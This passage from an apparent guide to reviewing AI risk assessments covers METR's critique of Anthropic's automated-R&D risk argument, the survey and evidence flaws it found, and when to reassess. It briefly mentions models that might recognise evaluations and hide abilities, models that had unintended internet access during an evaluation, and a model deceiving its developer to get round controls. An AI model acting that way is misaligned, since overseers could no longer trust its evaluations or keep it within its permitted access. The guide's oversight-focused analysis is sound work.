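The reviewer then asks what would happen to the main claim if each assumption were false. A mistake about one obscure method in the library would affect only that method, but a forgotten route would make the filter's accuracy almost irrelevant, because a malicious user could send everything that way. The reviewer should therefore spend most of the time looking for forgotten routes. Anthropic's argument has a similar weak point. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if its models did have strong covert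 abilities.

### METR's review of an Anthropic argument

One of the most detailed published reviews concerns the risk that AI will automate scientific research. This isn't a dual-use risk in the sense used here, but the review's method carries over well. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR identifies the claims this conclusion depends on. For each claim, METR assesses the reasoning and the information supplied separately, and states whether it believes the claim. The table gives three of the five claims.

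| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research in key fields and isn't very close | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe by this route is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |

Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 40% would have ticked it, so even 16 "unlikely" answers would not show that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding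 an option below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer.

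METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. AI that ran every experiment while people chose the direction of research could still speed up progress dramatically. An assessor of misuse can make the same mistake by checking only whether a model could do all the work for a novice, and overlooking whether it could remove just the hardest step.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, based on its own evaluations and the absence of any credible report, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR (2026) would probably have disagreed. A client should want its assessor to judge the conclusion separately from the argument for it, because a bad argument for a true conclusion gives no protection when someone reuses it for the next model.

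#### What changed afterwards

On 27 April METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections METR expected. The main correction was to the survey count, and the second version therefore omits one significant issue and one minor issue. Both versions are public, and METR recommends the original. Each has an appendix on how they differ, so readers of either can learn about the miscounted answer. METR still considered the argument inadequate, because the correction did not narrow the survey's wide range of answers.

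According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report includes scores from a test of how well models substitute for the company's researchers. Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and a stronger model that Anthropic uses only internally scored 62.8%. Readers can use scores like these to follow the trend from one report to the next, which they can't do with answers of "below 50%".

### Faults to look for

The Frontier Model Forum names some common flaws in safety arguments, and the published reviews contain good examples of them.

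**Absence of evidence.** METR gave weight to the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research. Similarly, in its March review of Anthropic's argument about sabotage by the same model, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Giving weight to a lack of reports is reasonable for automated research, because a company that managed it would probably boast about it. It is much weaker evidence about misuse, because someone preparing a weapon keeps quiet. Before a launch, there is no public record to consult.

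The reviewer should ask whether anyone would have noticed the harm if it had happened. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's monitoring would have detected it. He points out that in one evaluation its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a search of old records.

**Selective evidence.** Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could hardly have made the model look more dangerous. Anthropic didn't check whether any of the other eleven had also misread the question. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic put strong pressure on the five.

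An assessor can make the same error when rerunning tests. Suppose eight of 200 harmful requests pass a filter, and the assessor retries those eight and discards the two that the filter blocks the second time. The miss rate falls from 4% to 3%. It could not have risen, because the assessor didn't retry any of the 192 requests that the filter had blocked the first time.

**Circular reasoning.** Much of Anthropic's evidence that its models lack covert abilities comes from evaluations. Mowshowitz objects that a model with such abilities might recognise an evaluation and hide them, though he finds some reassurance in other evidence. In misuse work, the usual circular argument is that a filter is sound because it raises few alerts. Logging was off on Anthropic's contractor platforms, so an empty log there would have been no evidence of good behaviour.

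A risk report can be overconfident about attackers. In February Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It had examined how hard its filters were to beat but had overlooked the contractor platforms, in effect assuming that an attacker would gain access as a customer. A reviewer should mark every sentence that depends on what an attacker would need, know or bother to do, and ask who checked it.

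Mowshowitz also argues that if a developer lists eight ways things could go wrong and has an answer to each, those answers are weak evidence that it could handle a ninth. Once the safeguards are in place, a client can test this cheaply by paying a specialist who had no part in the project to write another threat model, then checking whether the safeguards hold against it.

Even a flawless review of documents cannot show whether a company's safeguards are running, because the documents describe how the company intends them to work.

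### Reviews of the biological chapters

METR's agreement with Anthropic shouldn't reassure a reader about chemical and biological weapons, because METR didn't review the two chapters on them in the February report. METR also says it lacks the expertise to judge whether automated AI research is a good early indicator for those fields.

SecureBio piloted a review of a recent Anthropic risk report. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes this kind of review as one in which an outsider has all the non-public data behind the risk determination, gets answers to follow-up questions, and publishes conclusions. The reviewers want every major release to be reviewed this way.

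They suspected that Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 too small a budget on one task, but with public evidence alone they could only estimate the shortfall. A reviewer with access to the non-public data could have asked for the score at a larger budget. A pilot review of one report doesn't cover the next, so SecureBio's review of the August chapter, which Anthropic has to approve before publication, needs to examine newer models and the corrected rating afresh.

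### Who should receive the findings

Executives need the decision, the results that bear on it and the recommendations on one page. For each recommendation, the company should then record either who will carry it out and by when, or why it refuses. Recommendations should be specific enough to check. METR's advice that Anthropic add a "below 1%" answer to its survey is a good example, because anyone can check at the next survey whether Anthropic followed it, which would have been impossible with advice to "improve survey quality".

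The board should receive the complete report, except for the hazardous annex, when the executives do. A formal right to request outside review helps only if someone uses it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. The report does contain a review by Claude itself, and Mowshowitz says Claude raised one of the same objections he did. Such criticism can be useful, but Anthropic trained Claude, and the report was about Claude's own family of models.

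Staff are also a useful audience for the full report, because engineers can spot descriptions that don't match the system they run. Anthropic, for example, publishes a redacted version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out its safety plans, and gives the full version to every full-time employee. The laboratory-assistant company could show its engineers the configuration section before the assessor signs the report, without letting them edit the findings.

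Regulators seldom see a deploying firm's assessment, since the disclosure and audit duties fall on developers. SecureBio, a non-profit, complains in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that companies often define the scope of testing themselves and that nothing ensures they act on what auditors find. It proposes that the US government require independent biological evaluations of any model it buys or deploys, and give liability protection to developers that submit to testing and address the risks. Someone would then have to judge whether a developer had done enough to address the risks to qualify for that protection.

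Customers usually see a summary, and the company's sales staff have an incentive to shorten it. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's to keep its findings from being taken out of context. A smaller client can agree that the assessor must approve any public description. The hospital group could then read that an outside assessor tested release 1.0 in January and February 2027, that the company restored the ordinary filter as a result, and that the planning software remains disconnected. The hospital group needs these details, and a description such as "independently assessed for biosecurity" would omit them.

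### When to reassess

METR began its official review on 6 March and delivered the two versions more than seven weeks later. By then Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, which the review explicitly didn't cover. A deploying firm can at least control when its own product changes.

| Event | What to repeat | Until then |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The tasks and filter tests that supported the launch decision | Stay on the old version |
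| New tool | The tasks with the tool connected; a new threat model if it operates machines | Keep it disconnected |
| New user group | Vetting tests, and the part of the threat model that describes the actor | Open no accounts for the group |
| Incident | A search of the logs for earlier cases, and a test of the safeguard that failed | Suspend the account and close the route |
| Newly found weakness | The same attack on this product, and any conclusion that relied on the weak part | Restrict the affected feature |

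The company itself decides on the first three, so it can require the assessor's approval before release. But if the developer withdraws the old version before the retest, the company must either suspend the assistant or run a version that nobody outside the developer has assessed.

Incidents need a definition, or managers will argue about whether one has occurred. The list in the policy framework that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 includes harm from a catastrophic risk and a model that deceives its developer to get round controls. Those are sensible grounds for telling a government, but far less serious incidents should trigger a retest. For the laboratory assistant, either a single harmful plan that reached a user or a planted test conversation that nobody noticed should be enough.

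A weakness can also be found in someone else's product. If a researcher publishes a way past the developer's filter, the company's assessor should try it on the assistant within days, even if the company has changed nothing.

Discoveries of this kind sometimes show that an old report was already wrong when the assessor signed it. Such a report needs a correction, whereas an ordinary product change only makes a report out of date. Anthropic corrected its February rating after it found the gap on the contractor platforms, and SecureBio publishes errata when it finds an error or changes its opinion. A company should send any correction to everyone who received the original report, including customers who have already signed contracts.

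The expiry date accounts for gradual changes that don't set off any of these triggers, such as better attack methods or staff growing careless with alerts. Six months is a judgement, but it matches the longest planned gap between Anthropic's risk reports.

### Telling an assessment from a reassurance

Suppose the hospital group is also considering a rival product, whose brochure states that independent experts tested it and found no evidence of biological risk. Five questions to the vendor would show how much that is worth:

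1. Which result would have changed the launch, and who wrote it down before testing began?
2. Which version did the experts test, with which tools and filters, and what has changed since?
3. What did they ask to see and not get?
4. How large a danger could their tests have missed?
5. What did the vendor change because of the findings, and which recommendations did it refuse?

A vendor with a real assessment can answer all of these questions without revealing anything hazardous. Some answers will be awkward. The laboratory-assistant company, for example, would have to say that its assessor never saw the model without its safeguards and couldn't tell whether the planning software helps a novice. If the rival can't name any result that would have delayed its launch, the hospital group should treat the brochure as advertising and ask for the full report.
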